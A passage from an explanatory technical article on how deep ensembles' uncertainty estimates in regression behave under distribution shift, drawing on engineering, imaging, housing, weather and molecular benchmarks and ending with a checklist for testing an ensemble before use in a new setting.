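The noise variance is 9 everywhere in this example, so any predicted variance above 9 must represent uncertainty about the curve. But the experiment has only one input variable and one simple function, and the evidence is a plot without coverage figures. The plot shows that members' predictions can diverge from one another away from the training data, but not that they diverge by the right amount or would do so with many input variables.

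### Beyond the last training point

The training loss is a sum over the training points, so it doesn't constrain the predicted variance anywhere else. Far from the data, the variance depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Moving away from the data in any direction, such a network eventually reaches its last bend, and each raw output is a straight line from there on. At a distance t beyond that point, member m has

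mean: aₘ + bₘt

raw variance output: cₘ + dₘt

With the softplus function, the predicted variance grows in proportion to t if dₘ is positive and falls to its minimum if dₘ is negative. No training point determines the sign of dₘ far from the training data. Even when dₘ is positive, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the distance, while the error of a line with the wrong slope grows in proportion to the distance.

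Disagreement between the members grows faster, because the variance of their means is eventually about t² times the variance of their slopes bₘ. The standard deviation of the means therefore grows in proportion to t. This supports the claim that ensembles widen, provided the slopes differ. Members with the same architecture and training data may have nearly the same slope, in which case they agree on a wrong extrapolation.

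In the cubic example, suppose the training inputs end at x = 4, where the curve's height is 64 and its slope is 48. Five members pass through that point and continue in straight lines, with slopes that average 48 and have a standard deviation of 5. All of them predict the noise variance correctly:

| Input | True curve | Ensemble's mean | Error of the mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
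| 4.5 | 91.1 | 88 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 216 | 160 | 56 | 10.4 |

The ensemble's uncertainty is reasonable just outside the training data. At x = 6 its intervals are much wider, but the curve is still more than five predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean, because every member misses the upward bend.

A shift can raise both the variance across seeds, V, and the shared error, B, in the earlier formula for the ensemble's gap, a + V(1 − 2/M) − B. The members' disagreement reflects only V. The ensemble becomes underconfident if V grows much more than B, and overconfident if B grows much more than V.

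### Engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) ran the most direct recent test, in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They used seven data sets and three kinds of test data. The first came from the same distribution as the training data. The second, a soft shift, overlapped with the training data but was concentrated in a different part of the range. The third, a hard shift, had little or no counterpart in the training data, such as concrete older than any training specimen or a turbine fault the model had never seen.

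The deep ensemble had five members. The benchmark has no single network that predicts a mean and a variance. The nearest comparisons are one network that predicts quantiles and one network with dropout:

| Method | 95% intervals, same distribution | Soft shift | Hard shift | Average width after hard shift, as a share of the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27% |
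| Dropout network | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |

The ensemble kept more coverage than the quantile network, but the two were also trained with different losses. The dropout network covered more outcomes than the ensemble and had narrower intervals, so using five separate networks had no general advantage. Under the hard shift, the ensemble's typical error grew about sevenfold, from 5% to 36% of the target's range, but its intervals did not widen as much.

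Under the soft shift, the ensemble covered 91% of outcomes overall but only 81% in the worst subgroup. On some data sets, that subgroup was the part of the range furthest from the training data.

Accuracy outside the training range depended heavily on whether a straight-line extrapolation suited the problem. In one run, the models were trained on the heating load of buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%. The ensemble's average prediction was 24.5 kWh/m², close to the observed 25.4. On ship resistance, which rises steeply at high speed, the median error across methods grew 70-fold.

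Lawal and colleagues studied an example of conditional shift in data from an air-quality sensor. They trained an ensemble on data from before December and tested it on the following months, when cold weather and sensor ageing changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide. The ensemble's monthly coverage from December to March was 77–84%. Checking the range of each input would not have revealed the problem, because at most 1.6% of the new cases lay outside the training range on any single input.

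### Images from other places

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, compared one Gaussian network with five on the same data. They first adjusted each model's 90% intervals on familiar validation images, so coverage before the shift was 90% for both. The table shows coverage on the test images, averaged over five repetitions:

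| Quantity predicted | Test images | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, from satellite images | Other African countries | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| Heart chamber volume | Hearts before contraction, instead of after | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Brain tumour size | Other scans from the same collection | 87.4% | 86.8% |
| Skin lesion size | Australia, instead of Austria | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other institutions | 58.9% | 54.9% |
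| Area of buildings | Rural Austria, instead of two US cities | 69.9% | 81.2% |

The ensemble's coverage was higher than the single network's on four of the six data sets, and averaged 78.6% compared with 75.6%, even though its intervals were shorter on all six for images like the training data. This fits the idea that an ensemble's intervals widen more after a shift, but they widened far too little. The differences on individual data sets are uncertain. For cell nuclei, the standard deviation of coverage between repetitions was nine percentage points for the single network and six for the ensemble.

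Two synthetic tests compared a gap in the training data with extrapolation, using the task of predicting a chair's angle between 0° and 90°. When training omitted the angles from 30° to 60°, coverage over the full range was 69.4% for one network and 73.1% for an ensemble of five. When training omitted both ends, leaving 15° to 75°, coverage was 62.3% for one network and 61.7% for the ensemble. If intervals still covered 90% of the angles within the training range, the ensemble covered about 39% of the missing middle angles and 5% of the missing end angles, compared with about 28% and 7% for the single network. The ensemble therefore helped in the gap but not beyond the edges, where all its members probably kept predicting angles close to those in the training data.

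### Housing, weather and climate

The opposite failure occurs too. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* removed the rows with extreme values of two important features from the training data and put them in the test set. On the California housing data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the results were as follows:

| | One network, before | One network, after | Five networks, before | Five networks, after |
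|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted variance | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Disagreement | – | – | 0.001 | 0.386 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

After the shift, disagreement among the networks rose almost 400-fold, and averaging their predictions removed most of the single network's error. On average, the single network's standard deviations were about 40% of what they should have been, while the ensemble's were about 3.6 times too large. A few extreme inputs probably dominate these averages, because the single network still had the better calibration scores, which count every case equally. On the diabetes data, the same procedure had little effect on the errors or the disagreement.

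Weather is a natural test because it drifts over time. *Shifts* (2021) provides 10 million temperature records for this purpose, with ensembles of boosted trees as baselines. Lakara and colleagues computed ENCE values for these baselines, given earlier, that were above 1 for both the ensemble and the single model. Underconfidence alone can't raise ENCE above 1, so both must have been overconfident in at least some cases. But these models are not neural networks, and the effect of the shift is unknown without separate values for familiar and unfamiliar weather.

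*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* found that in El Niño prediction under a simulated warming climate, disagreement between ensemble members rose along with the errors, while the members' own predicted uncertainty became less reliable. The task was classification, but disagreement had the same advantage over a learned estimate of noise.

Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't always rise on data unlike the training data. In the blood pressure study, the disagreement estimated earlier was smaller for new patients than for known ones, even though the errors were larger.

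### Ranking errors and matching their size

A predicted variance can be useful in two ways. It can rank the cases, so that larger variances go with larger errors, and its size can match the errors. Take the earlier calibrated ensemble, whose members predict a variance of 0.80 and disagree by 0.10. Suppose that on unfamiliar cases the disagreement rises to 0.80 and the squared error to 4.00:

| Cases | Predicted variance | Squared error | Coverage at 95% |
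|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar | 1.60 | 4.00 | 78% |

The ensemble correctly identifies the harder cases, but its variance for them is 2.5 times too small. This is good enough for choosing which predictions to check by hand, but not for setting a safety margin.

Under the hard shift in the engineering benchmark, the rank correlation between the ensemble's interval width and its absolute error had a median of 0.65 across the data sets, although coverage was only 60%. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found a similar pattern when predicting how genes respond to drugs whose core chemical structure was absent from training. Over 42 million drug-gene pairs, the average error rose steadily with the predicted standard deviation, with a correlation of 0.33, and the predictions were mildly overconfident.

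A correlation of 0.33 sounds poor, but even perfect standard deviations don't correlate perfectly with individual errors, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. For Gaussian errors, the correlation between the true standard deviations and the absolute errors is

r = 0.80 · c_v / √(c_v² + 0.36)

where c_v is the coefficient of variation of the standard deviations. With c_v = 0.33, as in the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4, r is only 0.38. To judge a measured correlation, one can keep the predicted variances, simulate errors from them and compute the correlation again, as in the reference test for the ENCE.

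How well the variance ranks predictions is worth measuring both on familiar and unfamiliar cases together and on the unfamiliar cases alone. The first measurement shows whether the variance flags unfamiliar inputs, and the second shows whether it separates good from bad predictions among them. Ranking does not show whether the variances are the right size, which can be checked with the average squared z-score, the coverage and the ENCE on the unfamiliar cases.

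Refusing to predict the most uncertain cases is a practical test of how well the uncertainty estimates rank cases. The error of the remaining predictions is a better score for this test than coverage, which is misleading. Gustafsson and colleagues rejected every image whose ensemble disagreement exceeded the 95th percentile on the validation images. On the heart data, this rejected 31% of the test images and lowered coverage from 79.6% to 76.3%, probably because the rejected images also had the widest intervals. On the chair data with both ends of the angle range missing from training, a third of the test images were unfamiliar but the rule rejected 23%, so at least three in ten of the unfamiliar images passed.

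### Why a correction fitted on familiar data can fail

The scaling factor is the square root of the average squared z-score on the held-out cases. In the table above, the factor fitted on familiar cases is 1, but the factor for unfamiliar cases would have to be 1.58, which can't be estimated from the familiar cases. Scaling can even make the intervals for unfamiliar inputs worse. If the ensemble is underconfident on familiar data, the fitted factor is below 1 and also narrows the intervals for unfamiliar inputs, where the extra width may have been useful. The factor of 0.135 that Yang and Yee fitted for 16 members would shrink those intervals to about a seventh of their width.

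Separate weights for the noise and the disagreement, as described earlier, could correct both rows of the table. But fitting these weights requires held-out cases with both low and high disagreement, and data similar to the training data may contain only cases with low disagreement.

Conformal intervals fail for the same reason, because their guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new ones to be exchangeable. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, isolated this effect. They predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using boosted trees, and tested on molecules whose core structure, or scaffold, didn't occur in training. The model and the test molecules stayed the same, and only the data for the conformal step changed:

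| Data for the conformal step | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules with familiar scaffolds | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| Molecules with new scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

Widening the intervals by 15% was enough to calibrate them on the new kind of molecule, but finding the right width required measurements of 428 such molecules. The conformal step added the same amount to every interval, so it did not change how the molecules ranked by interval width.

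Weighted conformal prediction is designed to work without new outcomes. It gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new inputs, and it returns an infinitely wide interval when too few do. In the engineering benchmark, it covered 95% of outcomes under the soft shift. Under the hard shift, it returned infinitely wide intervals for 85% of cases on average, which is sensible when the data contain nothing similar. It can't correct a conditional shift, because weighting the inputs doesn't change an outdated relationship between inputs and outcomes.

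If outcomes keep arriving, they can be used to update the correction to the predicted uncertainty. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) does this on the Shifts temperature data, where errors increase sharply relative to the predicted uncertainty once the forecasts reach periods absent from training.

### Checks before using an ensemble in a new setting

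1. **Imitate the shift.** Hold out a whole site, year, family of molecules or end of the range, whichever resembles the planned use. Train the ensemble and a single network without it, and measure coverage and the average squared z-score there. Repeat this with other held-out groups, because the result can differ greatly between them.
2. **Keep related measurements together.** Lawal and colleagues had data with many rows from each jet engine. When they drew the conformal calibration cases from individual rows instead of whole engines, coverage on new engines fell by 2–6 percentage points, even without a deliberate shift.
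3. **Compare the new inputs with the training inputs.** Look for values outside the training range and for a rise in disagreement. Either is a warning, but low disagreement doesn't show that the predictions are safe.
4. **Measure some outcomes in the new setting.** About 100 cases give a useful first estimate of the average squared z-score, and even fewer can reveal a large rise in error. Across 77 combinations of method and data set in the engineering benchmark, the growth in error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage.
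5. **Refit the correction on part of those cases and test it on the rest.** If the ranking is good, one factor may be enough. If it is poor, rescaling can restore the average coverage but can't show which predictions to trust.
6. **Decide what happens when the ensemble isn't reliable.** The options include a wider fixed margin, a new measurement or a human decision. Keep comparing predictions with outcomes after deployment, since a conditional shift may begin later without any visible change in the inputs.
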